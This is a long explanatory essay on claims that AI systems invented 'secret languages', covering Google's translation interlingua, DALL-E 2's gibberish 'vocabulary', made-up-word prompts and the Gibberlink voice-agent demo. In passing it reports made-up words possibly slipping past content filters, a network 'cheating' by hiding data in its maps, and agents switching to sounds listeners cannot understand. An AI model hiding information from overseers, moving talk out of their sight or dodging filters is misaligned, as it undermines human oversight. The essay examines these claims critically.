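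Translation between closely related languages was not always good either. In another network, translation from Ukrainian to Russian scored only 16.73 without direct examples and 30.53 when the training included them from the start.

The table also shows that training on both pairs in both directions raised the zero-shot score by 3 points, even though the new directions, from Spanish and into Portuguese, were the reverse of what the test required. Johnson and colleagues believe this was possible only because the network had learned a form of interlingua.

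The higher score has another possible explanation. In the first network, Portuguese input always led to English output and English input to Spanish, so the source language determined the target and the token added no information. In the second, an English sentence could go into Spanish or Portuguese, so the network had to learn to use the token. A Portuguese sentence with a Spanish token would then be more likely to come out in Spanish. That could have raised the score without any change in how the network represented meaning. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

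### What the researchers saw

To look for an interlingua more directly, the researchers took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean. A network trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translated each version into the other two languages, which gave six translations per sentence and 444 in total. They recorded the context vector at every step, collecting 9,978 vectors.

Each vector has 1,024 numbers, too many to plot directly. The researchers used t-SNE, a method that places each vector in three-dimensional space and keeps close neighbours close as far as possible. They joined the points of each translation with a line and gave all the translations of one sentence the same colour. The colours did not affect the positions of the points.

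The points formed clusters, mostly of a single colour. One cluster consisted of translations, from all three source languages, of a sentence about the stratosphere. If the network had kept each language pair separate, the points should have grouped by language instead.

The pattern was less clear in a second network, the weaker of the two Portuguese–Spanish systems. The researchers plotted 153 sentences in each of three directions: Portuguese to English, English to Spanish, and Portuguese to Spanish without direct examples (zero-shot). Many of the zero-shot translations lay in a large region of their own, while others lay near the translations that the network had learned from examples.

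Zero-shot translations that the network represented separately from trained ones also tended to be worse. The researchers treated each translation as a path through the 1,024-dimensional space. They compared each zero-shot translation with a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction by averaging the distance between matching points on the two paths, such as the points a quarter or half of the way along. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42, so translations further away generally scored lower. Distance accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in the scores (the square of the correlation).

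This is better evidence than the clusters because it uses the original numbers rather than the picture and connects them to translation quality. It is still only a correlation. An unusual or difficult sentence might both lie further away and be harder to translate, without one causing the other. The network also translated the sentences in the separate region, though less well, so successful zero-shot translation does not by itself prove that a sentence passed through a common representation.

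### What a t-SNE picture can establish

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who co-wrote the Google paper, had recently published a guide to the mistakes people make with these pictures. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that the size of a cluster means nothing, because the method expands dense groups of points and contracts sparse ones. The distance between clusters may mean nothing either. The result also depends on a setting that is roughly a guess about how many close neighbours each point has. With a low value, 500 random points appeared to form dramatic clusters. For some data, running the program twice produces quite different pictures.

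Each of Google's clusters contained the same sentence in three languages, so random clumping does not explain them well. The picture is reasonable evidence that translations of the same sentence had similar context vectors, but it cannot show how similar they were, or how far the zero-shot region in the other network really lay from the rest.

It also can't show that the similarity came from meaning alone. Johnson and colleagues mention that Japanese and Korean text shares many word pieces, including numbers, names and dates. The stratosphere sentence has two numbers and a unit that might look the same in all three languages. A stricter test would include sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings, such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog". If those sentences lay far apart but each lay close to its own translations, that would be much stronger evidence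 that the similarity came from meaning.

The researchers also tried to make a network write something between two languages. The tokens for "to Japanese" and "to Korean" each have a list of numbers, which can be called *J* and *K*. In place of either token they put the mixture

(1 − *w*) × *J* + *w* × *K*

With *w* at 0 the output should be Japanese, and with *w* at 1 it should be Korean. The researchers joked that values in between might produce "Japarean". Usually the output switched from one language to the other at around 0.5. In one example, a value of 0.58 gave a sentence that began in a mixture of Japanese and Korean, and 0.60 gave Korean with an unnatural word order. In an experiment with Russian and Belarusian, some intermediate values produced Ukrainian.

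The supposed interlingua never appeared as output. Even when the researchers set the target partway between two languages, the network wrote in existing human languages or mixed them. This is unsurprising, since the decoder had only learned to produce text in those languages.

### Later tests

Testing the interlingua idea properly required more languages and a measurement instead of a picture. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019), Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, also at Google, studied a network with a newer design than the 2016 system. It was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. For the comparison, they used nearly 3,000 sentences that had translations in every language.

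At each layer, they averaged the network's numbers over each sentence to get one list per sentence. They then compared two languages at a time with a method called SVCCA. It first keeps the directions in which each language's lists vary most, enough to retain 99% of the variation. It then rotates and stretches the two sets of lists until they correlate as well as possible. The score is the average of the resulting correlations, and 1 is a perfect match.

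This measure is generous because the score would still be perfect if the lists for every French sentence differed from the English ones by the same fixed amount, even though a plot would show two separate groups. A true interlingua should therefore score close to 1. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), an overview of the field, reports scores of around 0.5 to 0.6 for translation into English, which tend to rise through the layers of the encoder. Kudugunta and colleagues describe the representations at the top of the encoder as "far from perfectly aligned".

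The similarities followed language families. Slavic languages grouped together, and so did the branches within them. Serbian and Croatian are very similar, but in the data Serbian was in Cyrillic letters and Croatian in Roman ones. They were still each other's nearest neighbours from the first layer, and by the top of the encoder their representations coincided. This is strong support for part of the 2016 claim, because the two had no word pieces in common, so shared spelling cannot explain the match. But the network shared most between related languages, whereas an interlingua would treat all languages alike.

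Another finding is harder to reconcile with an interlingua, which would represent a sentence's meaning the same way whatever the target language. When the network translated out of English, its representation of the English sentence changed with the target language, and the differences grew from layer to layer. For example, the same sentence was represented by different numbers when the target was Turkish than when it was Thai. The result for the last layer is less certain, because the divergence there disappeared when the researchers compared individual tokens instead of sentence averages. They suspect that the token method caused the disappearance.

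The researchers also retrained the network on one language pair at a time, for 12 pairs. Retraining on Turkish or Kyrgyz left the representations of other Turkic languages largely unchanged, and those of languages with a lot of data, such as Chinese and German, hardly changed whichever pair they used. Where a language's representations changed a lot, its translations got worse, so the shared representations were closely connected with how well the system worked.

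None of these comparisons shows directly that a network uses the same internal step for several languages. Testing that requires changing the step and seeing what happens to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model rather than a translation system. The model completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

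The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something a person can recognise. Features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite were active in all three languages, while other features depended on the language of the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This is much stronger evidence of a shared step than a cluster in a picture. But the model also needed its language-specific features to answer in the right language, and the researchers found signs that English had a privileged position.

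The 2016 claim has held up well in its modest form, which is that a network trained on many languages can represent sentences with the same meaning in partly similar ways and use what they share. The stronger claim, that all languages pass through one neutral representation, has not held up. How much is shared varies and is not fully known. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that earlier work, including the studies by Johnson and Kudugunta and their colleagues, had not measured these effects for each language and had paid less attention to what the shared representations contribute to translation.

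### From "interlingua" to "secret language"

Google was inconsistent about how strong the evidence was. The paper's abstract describes analyses that hint at a "universal interlingua representation", and the introduction refers to "early evidence". Later, the paper reports "strong visual evidence" of a shared representation in several networks, and the conclusion treats the interlingua as shown by the pictures. The blog post called the clusters "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network".

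That phrase is no stronger than the paper's conclusion. The blog's omissions matter more. Schuster and colleagues showed only the tidy Japanese, Korean and English picture and did not mention the network in which zero-shot sentences were separate from the others. They also gave no scores, so readers could not see that translating through English worked better. They did explain what they meant by an interlingua.

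The press soon dropped the explanation. On 23 November, Bayle (2016) made the claim with three different degrees of certainty in *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language*, an article for the Philippine news site Inquirer that credits TechCrunch. In the picture caption, the AI "may have developed" an internal language. In the text, it "appears to have created its own secret internal language". The headline omits "may", "appears" and "internal".

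The next day, the Indian site Firstpost published *The AI behind Google Translate has created its own language* (Madanapalle, 2016), which quoted Google's phrase "universal interlingua representation" below the headline. Firstpost reported that the AI had generated such a representation, but the paper's abstract says only that its analyses hint at one. Silicon UK's *Google AI Creates Its Own Universal Language For Smart Translation* turned the same idea into a "universal language", based on three languages in the picture Google had published.

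The word "secret" seems to have come from the difficulty of understanding neural networks. HotHardware's *Don't Freak But Google Researchers Discovered Their AI Translation Tool Invented Its Own Secret Language* begins by saying that the AI had "sort of, kind of" created such a language. After explaining that Google's developers were unsure which concepts the network had learned, it concludes that the AI "has created its own secret language we humans do not fully understand". The network was hard to understand, but that doesn't mean anything was being hidden. Google's engineers could read every number in it at every step, and they had just published a picture of thousands of its vectors. Training scored the network on its translations, so it did not reward concealment.

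Google's system also wasn't communicating with another system, since its encoder and decoder are parts of one network. Its internal representations are like the intermediate steps in mental arithmetic. Someone working out 17 × 6 may get 60 and 42 before getting 102, but those numbers are not messages, so no one is being shut out of a conversation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one translation agent did send text to the other.

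Some reports left the invented-language claim out of their headlines but made a different mistake. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google Translate can understand words it doesn't actually know yet* (2016), was wrong because the network had been trained on both languages and lacked only examples of translation between them.

*Google AI translation tool starts to teach itself* (Davies, 2016), published on the trade site Telecoms.com, was the most sober report of that week. Davies assured readers that the AI "hasn't created its own language to hide evil intentions from its human masters", and called the work a clever but incremental advance. Further down, though, he wrote that the system "would appear to have created its own language". His account of the method was also confused. He described the system as pairing a phrase's English–Japanese translation with its English–Korean translation, which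 sounds more like translating through English than zero-shot translation.

Mosca's technical explanation has the same mismatch between headline and text. The phrase "speaks its own language" appears in the title, but the text describes an internal representation. The description is accurate, except that Mosca calls the representation completely independent of the languages involved. A commenter asked whether the system could translate English into English "via Googlebrain-speak", which suggests that the title made more of an impression than the explanation.

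The World Economic Forum's *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language* used "seems" in its headline and acknowledged that the interlingua might be basic. But it also said that the system had created something "with no human direction". People had chosen the data, the shared vocabulary, the token for the target language and the measure that training improved. As with every neural network, they had not specified the numbers that training produced.

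### An essay and its disclaimer

Gil Fewster, who said he was not an expert, gave the fullest version of the story in an essay on the programming site freeCodeCamp. He called Google's blog post possibly the most astonishing article about machine learning he had read in 2016. He wrote that Google Translate had invented its own language because "the software determined over time that this was the most efficient way" to translate.

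Reporters made the same efficiency claim about Facebook's bots the following summer, and some of them also cited Google's system as an earlier case. The claim was no better supported in Google's case. During training, the software never compares possible methods to choose one. Zero-shot translation took half as long as going through English, but it was less accurate in the tests where the paper compared the two.

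After readers who knew the field replied to him, Fewster added a disclaimer at the top of the essay. It said that many people with far more expertise had told him the work was "evolutionary, not revolutionary", and that he was guilty of anthropomorphising in parts of the text. In his notes, he marked the paragraph about the invented language as corrected or retracted and directed readers to two of the replies. He left the essay itself unchanged so that people could compare his first reaction with what the experts said. His disclaimer appears before the claim, whereas the Independent put its note at the end of its story about Facebook.

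## Probing from outside: the "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

Giannis Daras, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and his co-author Alexandros Dimakis could study DALL-E 2 only by sending prompts to OpenAI's service and looking at the pictures that came back. Google's researchers, by contrast, could read every number inside their translation network. In a June 2022 paper, Daras and Dimakis concluded from the prompts and pictures that the image generator "seems to have a hidden vocabulary".

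### Farmers, birds and whales

Daras and Dimakis asked DALL-E 2 for pictures containing writing, using prompts such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." DALL-E 2 drew the farmers well but rendered text poorly, so the subtitles were gibberish. When the researchers entered the gibberish as new prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables.

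They did the same with a picture of two whales talking about food. They read the writing in it as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea." or something close to that. When they used this text as a prompt, DALL-E 2 produced images of seafood.

The only success rate in the paper is for a longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". About half of the images it produced showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. Daras and Dimakis call the bird phrase "much more robust" but give no figure for it. They also warn that some gibberish returned random images and that finding phrases that worked took a lot of experimentation. They don't say how many phrases they tried, so it is hard to judge whether the successes were more than luck. Two working phrases out of 200 would be much weaker evidence than two out of three.

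Even the bird phrase did not always produce birds. When Daras and Dimakis asked for it in different artistic styles, DALL-E 2 sometimes drew flying insects, so they describe the constant element as "something that flies".

The copying step also required judgement, because the letters in the pictures were distorted. In Daras's posts on Twitter, the second word of the bird phrase ends in "-tars", while in the paper it ends in "-tais". The whales' phrase is shorter in several news reports than in the paper. If both spellings of the bird phrase really returned birds, its last letters can't have mattered much. But when a distorted word can be read in several ways, someone can try each reading as a prompt and keep the one that works.

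Daras and Dimakis treated their combined prompt, the bird phrase "eating" the bug phrase, as a sign that the vocabulary could form sentences. But birds usually eat bugs rather than the reverse, so a generator that picked up only the ideas of birds, bugs and eating, and ignored their order, would have drawn the same scene. Swapping the two phrases would have been a better test, although DALL-E 2 might have failed it in plain English too. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), reports that the system had trouble giving each of two cubes the right colour. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that it could use one English word for two purposes at once, for instance by drawing both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture.

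### Hilton's whales

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, responded to Daras on Twitter with his own tests. He repeated the prompt for two talking whales. According to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, the first few pictures had no legible text, so he kept generating more until he got one with legible text, which read "Evve waeles". Hilton thought this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and concluded that Daras "got lucky" with the phrase that produced pictures of food.

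He also changed the wording around the phrases. If the bug phrase meant bugs, adding "3D render" should have produced computer-graphics bugs. Instead it produced undersea creatures and rocks, Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reported.

Hilton granted that the bird phrase returned birds every time. His best guess was "random chance", or perhaps that the phrase looked like the Latin name of a species. The phrase could by chance be one that DALL-E 2 treats as "bird", and it would then return birds every time. Luck in the individual pictures can't explain the result, because if one picture in twenty showed a bird whatever the prompt, ten bird pictures in a row would come up about once in ten trillion attempts.

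The AI researcher Joscha Bach had argued for something like this in a thread on 31 May (Bach, 2022). He wrote that the bird result was not a hoax, but that its connection with the writing in the pictures was spurious. DALL-E 2 drew different "secret words" every time, and in his view these were random strings, some of which happened to produce a consistent kind of picture. He gave no counts, and the account he was criticising also lacked numbers.

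Hilton and Bach thus accepted that a nonsense phrase can reliably return birds, but they doubted that the writing in the pictures was related to what the pictures were about. The gibberish would resemble a vocabulary only if it were, since a string that merely has an effect is not a code. The evidence for such a link is thin. The vegetables and the seafood match the original prompts, but the birds match only if we assume that the farmers were talking about birds. A phrase that returned tractors, dogs or rain would have fit a prompt about two farmers just as well.

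Daras and Dimakis knew of at least some of the reaction when they finished their paper, because they thank people on Twitter for constructive feedback. In the abstract, they put "(sometimes)" before the claim that the long phrase means bugs, and in a passage on limitations they concede how hard it was to find phrases that worked. They then fall back on the more modest point that a system that behaves unpredictably is a concern even if it does so rarely. This is easier to defend than the claim of a hidden vocabulary, and it matters in practice because made-up words might get past content filters that look for particular real ones.

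### Why nonsense returns anything at all

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Training makes the lists more similar for a picture and its own caption, and more different for mismatched pairs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an image generator of this kind starts from noise and removes it in steps, each based on the unfinished picture and the numbers for the prompt.

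A common way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. Suppose the lists had only two numbers each, with "bird" at (3, 4), "house" at (4, −3) and a nonsense word at (4, 3). The nonsense word has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with "bird" and 7/25, or 0.28, with "house". A generator guided by the nonsense word's numbers would probably draw something like a bird.

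The text encoder cannot reject a word as unknown. It turns any string into a list of numbers, every list is closer to some concepts than to others, and the generator always draws something. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the numbers for the bird phrase were close to those for "bird", but they could not check this from outside the model.

A possible reason lies in how CLIP cuts up words. It uses byte pair encoding, a method that starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text. The program keeps a list of these joins and applies them in the same order to any new word. Suppose the list contained just four joins, in this order: p + l, pl + o, a + p and ap + o. "Apoploe" would then go through these stages:

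- a · p · o · p · l · o · e
- a · p · o · pl · o · e
- a · p · o · plo · e
- ap · o · plo · e
- apo · plo · e

With the same four joins, "Apodidae", the Latin name for the swift family, would begin with "apo", and "Ploceidae", the weaver family, with "plo". In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, ran all three words through CLIP's actual tokenizer, which has tens of thousands of joins. He thinks the nonsense phrase may return birds at least partly because it shares the first pieces of these two family names.

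The same process helps to explain the bad spelling. OpenAI's researchers suspected that CLIP's numbers do not record spelling precisely. They also pointed out that a model given whole pieces of text does not receive the individual letters inside them. It can learn to draw a piece only if that piece appears written out in its training pictures.

Millière offers the explanation from bird families as a possibility and does not test it. A simple test would have been to replace "Apo" or "plo" with another piece, leave the rest of the phrase alone and see whether the birds disappear. One reason to doubt the explanation is that "Apo" also begins "apology" and "apostle", so it isn't specific to birds. The explanation also leaves out the phrase's long second word and doesn't apply to "Vicootes", for which nobody seems to have proposed a similar derivation. Daras and Dimakis looked for misspelled words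 from other languages among their phrases and found none.

Hilton's remark about Latin names suggests a looser version, in which the phrase resembles species names in general. This fits the bug phrase fairly well, since when it failed to return bugs, it mostly returned other animals. But a general resemblance to Latin would not explain why the other phrase returned birds in particular.

### Words that Millière built to work

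Daras and Dimakis had taken their strings from the text DALL-E 2 drew in its images. Millière instead made up words by combining parts of real words that shared a meaning. For birds, he combined Italian "uccelli", French "oiseaux", German "Vögel" and Spanish "pájaros" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds in response. "Farpapmaripterling", made from four words for butterfly, produced images of butterflies. He calls this macaronic prompting, after the old term for verse that mixes languages.

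These words work because DALL-E 2 learned from captions in several languages, so their fragments already had associations with birds or butterflies. A person who knows the four languages can work out most of them.

Millière found that he didn't have to split words at the tokenizer's boundaries. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", which cut the same words in arbitrary places, also produced images of birds, which is odd if shared pieces explain the effect. The encoder evidently responded to more than exact matches, though it may still have used whatever smaller pieces were left.

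He also tried made-up words that contain no meaningful fragment but look like a certain kind of word, a method he calls evocative prompting. "Vacyloraxin" resembles the name of a medicine, and DALL-E 2 drew it as a medicine. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes from a German or Austrian village. Made-up species names produced images of living things, and adding bits of English made the images more specific. "Scariosus ferocianensis" gave scorpions and similar creatures, while "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals. These results support Hilton's guess that a string can work because it looks like a Latin name.

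Millière then gave some of the words to DALL-E mini, a separate, smaller system with a different tokenizer. Many of them worked there too. But "farpapmaripterling" returned mushrooms, even though both systems drew butterflies for "maripofarterling", which has much the same fragments in a different order. "Voiscellpajaraux" returned French-looking houses, and Millière wonders whether this was because the word looks French. If so, DALL-E 2 responded to the parts of the word, while DALL-E mini responded to its general appearance.

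These differences are a problem for the idea of an AI vocabulary. English speakers agree on what "bird" means and can teach it to someone who doesn't know the word, but whether "voiscellpajaraux" means birds or houses depends on which program processes it.

Millière shows a few sample pictures for each word. He says he did not hand-pick the pictures for one group of mixed-language words, which includes "farpapmaripterling", but he doesn't say this about the others. He does not count successes or compare his words with random ones, so the study shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

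### What a fair test would need

To test the hidden vocabulary, researchers would have to choose the strings before anyone sees the pictures they produce. Suppose they ask DALL-E 2 for 30 captioned pictures, three on each of ten subjects. Two people who don't know the subjects copy out every caption. The researchers generate 20 pictures from each caption, and other people, who haven't seen the original prompts, say which of the ten subjects each set fits best. Guessing would give about three right answers out of 30, and eight or more less than 1% of the time.

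The same judges should also see pictures generated from random strings of similar length. If those pictures are equally consistent, the consistency of the bird phrase is not evidence of anything special about captions. Testing a string in a differently worded prompt, such as Hilton's with "3D render", would show whether it keeps its effect.

Studies of language models already use safeguards of this sort. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) had a model write gibberish instructions in different styles, some heavy in consonants and others in vowels or symbols, so that the results would not depend on one kind of nonsense. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) asked 281 students to pick three words from a list of seven made-up ones, three of which a model had linked to a particular sense or kind of movement. Guessing would find 42.9% of those three on average, and the paper compares all its results with that figure.

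Readers can no longer type "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into DALL-E 2 in the ordinary way to see what it draws. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company removed the model from its developer service on 12 May 2026, six months after announcing the change. OpenAI also planned to retire the DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT at the end of August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. In some cases OpenAI may let developers arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date, so someone could conceivably still repeat the test.

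### Two hundred invented words

The closest thing to a fair test uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, another generator that relies on a CLIP text encoder and that anyone can run on their own computer. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) made 200 words that open with letter clusters found in English words with related meanings, such as the "gl" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". He combined these openings with suggestive middles and endings, such as "-oid" or "-us". For comparison, he used 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, and four words with known results, including "Crungus", a nonsense word that became popular in 2022 because image generators kept drawing a similar creature for it.

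Fraser generated 16 pictures for each string, 5,664 in all. For each picture, he used a program to find the most similar one among all the others. A string's score is the share of its 16 pictures whose most similar picture came from the same string.

| Kind of string | Number | Average score | Strings with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words and "Crungus" | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Built from suggestive parts | 200 | 0.37 | 7 |
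| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.14 | 1 |

Words with suggestive parts did clearly better than random ones, as expected from Millière's results. Fraser describes the effect as one of sound, but the text encoder receives only pieces of spelling. A piece such as "oid" appears many times in its training data, in words like "android" and "humanoid".

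The results for the random strings are more relevant to the bird phrase. By chance, a picture's closest match would come from the same string 0.26% of the time (15 in 5,663). For the unpronounceable strings, this happened 14% of the time. Even arbitrary letters therefore lead the generator to produce fairly consistent images, as Bach had said of DALL-E 2 without giving numbers.

Three of the 150 random strings (2%) got a perfect score. At that rate, someone who tried 50 strings would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one with a perfect score. The rate for DALL-E 2 may have been quite different, but this result shows how a patient search could turn up a string as reliable as the bird phrase even if the writing in the pictures meant nothing.

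Fraser then checked whether the strings with perfect scores were nonsense, and several were not. "Gopis", one of his random strings, is the name for the milkmaids in stories about the Hindu god Krishna. "Coxen" occurs in the name of an Australian parrot. "Skogum" contains the Swedish word for forest, and the generator had drawn forests. These examples are a reason to be cautious about calling an unfamiliar string meaningless.

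He ended up with three words that he considers new: "snudgeoid", which returned robots, "crashax", which returned off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which returned a cartoon character in the style of the *Asterix* comics. But he had excluded "crashor" because "crash" is an English word, and "groomus" because of "groom". By the same rule, he should have excluded "crashax" and "broomix", leaving only "snudgeoid", which ends like "android".

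The scores also measure only how much the pictures for a string resemble each other. No one labelled the pictures blind, so the study doesn't establish how often a string produces a recognisable object. Fraser explained the three words after he had seen the pictures.

### Garbled text and language models

The effect also occurs with text. For *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), researchers searched for garbled versions of ordinary passages that language models could translate back into the original. They then replaced each passage with its garbled version and left the questions about it in normal English. A range of models, including models from different companies, could use the garbled text. Because a model might rely on a few surviving keywords, the researchers also made simple mathematics problems, where keywords alone should not be enough.

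This is better evidence than the DALL-E 2 study provided that text that looks like nonsense to a person can still carry detailed information for a machine. It doesn't show that nonsense in general has meaning. The search kept only strings that models could decode, so the meaning was built in, as it was in Millière's made-up words. Calling the results "unnatural languages" also goes too far, because the strings are garbled versions of messages that people had already written in a human language.

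People also respond to nonsense words. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), people chose between pairs of made-up words, and the combined ratings of three language models agreed with them on 80.8% of 440 items, compared with about half expected from guessing. Part of the agreement could be due to the researchers' use of language models to generate and screen the words. Still, a person can think one invented word sounds more suitable than another without sharing a hidden vocabulary with anyone, and a model trained on human text could learn many of the same associations.

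### A phrase that came from the researcher

Daras announced the finding on Twitter at the end of May, writing that "DALLE-2 has a secret language" and giving the bird phrase and its supposed meaning. The word "secret" came from him, whereas in 2016 the press itself had added it to the story of Google's interlingua. The paper is worded more carefully, with "hidden vocabulary" in its title and its experiments described as "a very preliminary study".

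Most outlets repeated the post's claim. HotHardware stated it as fact in its headline, *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, as the site had done with Google's system six years earlier. The article also joked about Skynet and, further down, quoted Hilton as saying "No, DALL-E doesn't have a secret language". He immediately qualified this with "or at least", but the headline reflects neither the denial nor the qualification.

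In *Speak to Me*, an article for Futurism, Tangermann wrote that DALL-E 2 "appears to have created its own written language" and attributed the claim to Daras. He also suggested that the system might be "even more powerful and mysterious than we thought". The episode could as easily support the opposite conclusion, since it began with DALL-E 2 failing to spell "vegetables".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* used the paper's term without its caution, reporting that "in numerous experiments" the researchers "were able to show" that the vocabulary existed. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said in its subtitle that the generator "invents its own words and concepts", but noted that the paper contained only a handful of quantitative results.

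Other outlets wrote better headlines. IFLScience, which had repeated the shutdown story about Facebook's bots in 2017, attributed the claim of a secret language to a researcher and described Hilton's whale test in some detail. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* posed the claim as a question, although its opening described a language "to talk about objects" when DALL-E 2 was not communicating with anyone.

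Vice's headline did not mention a language, and its article raised the objections early. The article then compared the case with a Google network that turned satellite images into street maps and had been "cheating" by hiding data in the maps. The comparison is misleading because that network stored information where people did not notice it, whereas DALL-E 2's gibberish was visible and no one has shown that it contained any information.

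Hilton replied so quickly that many of the articles reporting the claim also included his objections, whereas in 2017 readers had to wait for a separate correction. The headlines at HotHardware and The Decoder still carried only the claim.

Vice, HotHardware and IFLScience noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and IFLScience expected to know more once it had been. Review could have improved the wording, but it would not have settled the matter unless the reviewers also asked how many strings Daras and Dimakis had tried and discarded.

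## Demonstrations and viral posts: Gibberlink in 2025 and Moltbook in 2026

In the Gibberlink demonstration, two voice agents exchanged information in sounds that a listener could not understand, whereas no second system ever received DALL-E 2's gibberish. But Starkov and Pidkuiko had supplied the sounds, so the demonstration is not a good candidate for a language invented by AI.

### What the agents were told to do

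Starkov and Pidkuiko had 24 hours to build Gibberlink at the London hackathon run by ElevenLabs, which sells software that lets a language model hold a spoken conversation. Speech recognition turns the other party's words into text, the model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The two engineers told one agent to get a hotel room for a wedding and the other to act as the hotel's booking system.

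The spoken part of their video is a few lines long, and IFLScience printed most of it. The hotel's agent offers to help. The caller answers, "Hi there, I'm an AI agent calling on behalf of Boris Starkov", and asks whether the hotel is available for weddings. The hotel's agent replies that it is an AI assistant too and asks, "would you like to switch to Gibberlink mode for more efficient communication?" The caller agrees, and both devices start to chirp.

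Each agent had a tool, a piece of code that a language model can ask the surrounding program to run. The tool's instructions, quoted in the OpenAI forum post *Gibberlink*, allowed the agent to switch only if the other party was an AI agent and had agreed. The tool ended the ElevenLabs call and started ggwave, and the same language model continued the conversation. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the makers did not tell either agent that the other was an AI.

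The agents therefore had to recognise each other, which was easy because the caller said what it was in its first sentence. The hotel's agent got the name "Gibberlink mode" from its instructions. The language models only had to judge when the conditions were met and word their messages.

Starkov denied that the demonstration was scripted or staged, and pointed out that ElevenLabs had audited the code. ElevenLabs was not a neutral auditor, since the video advertised its product, but the code is public, so others can check it. The demonstration was unscripted in the sense that nobody had written the agents' lines, but the makers had picked the roles, conditions and sound format so that the switch would happen.

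The agents followed a rule, written as an instruction in the tool, to switch when they detected another AI. Because a language model applied the rule, the makers did not have to list every way a caller might reveal that it was an AI. The communications company Infobip is wrong to claim on its page *Gibberlink*, updated in 2026, that the agents "aren't following a rule" when they switch.

### From letters to tones

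Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian developer, wrote ggwave to send small amounts of data between devices that have no other connection, and nothing in it is specific to AI. Hackaday's *ggwave sings the songs of your data* (2022) described ggwave two and a half years before the hackathon and suggested using it for notifications, web addresses or settings.

The program starts with text that a computer has already stored as numbers. Each ordinary English letter takes up one byte, which is eight bits (ones and zeros). The program cuts each byte into two halves of four bits, and four bits can form 16 different patterns, from 0000 to 1111. It sends three bytes at a time, so it has six halves to send at once. Each half has its own set of 16 tones, one for every pattern, which makes 96 tones in all. They are 46.875 Hz apart and, in the audible version, begin at 1,875 Hz. The tone for a half is

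tone = 1,875 + 46.875 × (16 × *g* + *v*)

where *g* is the half's position, counted from 0 to 5, and *v* is the value of its four bits, from 0 to 15.

The word "bed" has three letters and so fits into one step. If the halves go out in the order in which a person would write them, the tones are these:

| Half | Bits | Value | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, first | 0110 | 6 | 2,156 Hz |
| b, second | 0010 | 2 | 2,719 Hz |
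| e, first | 0110 | 6 | 3,656 Hz |
| e, second | 0101 | 5 | 4,359 Hz |
| d, first | 0110 | 6 | 5,156 Hz |
| d, second | 0100 | 4 | 5,813 Hz |

The speaker plays all six tones together as a chord, then moves on to the next three bytes. Engineers call this method frequency-shift keying because the choice of frequency carries the data. Changing "bed" to "bad" would lower the fourth tone to 4,172 Hz and leave the other five the same. The chords for "bed" and "cot" have much less in common, although the words are closer in meaning, because the tones encode spelling, as Morse code does.

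A special sound marks the start of a transmission and another marks the end. The receiving program records what lies between them and uses a standard technique called a Fourier transform to calculate how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then looks up which bits the tones stand for.

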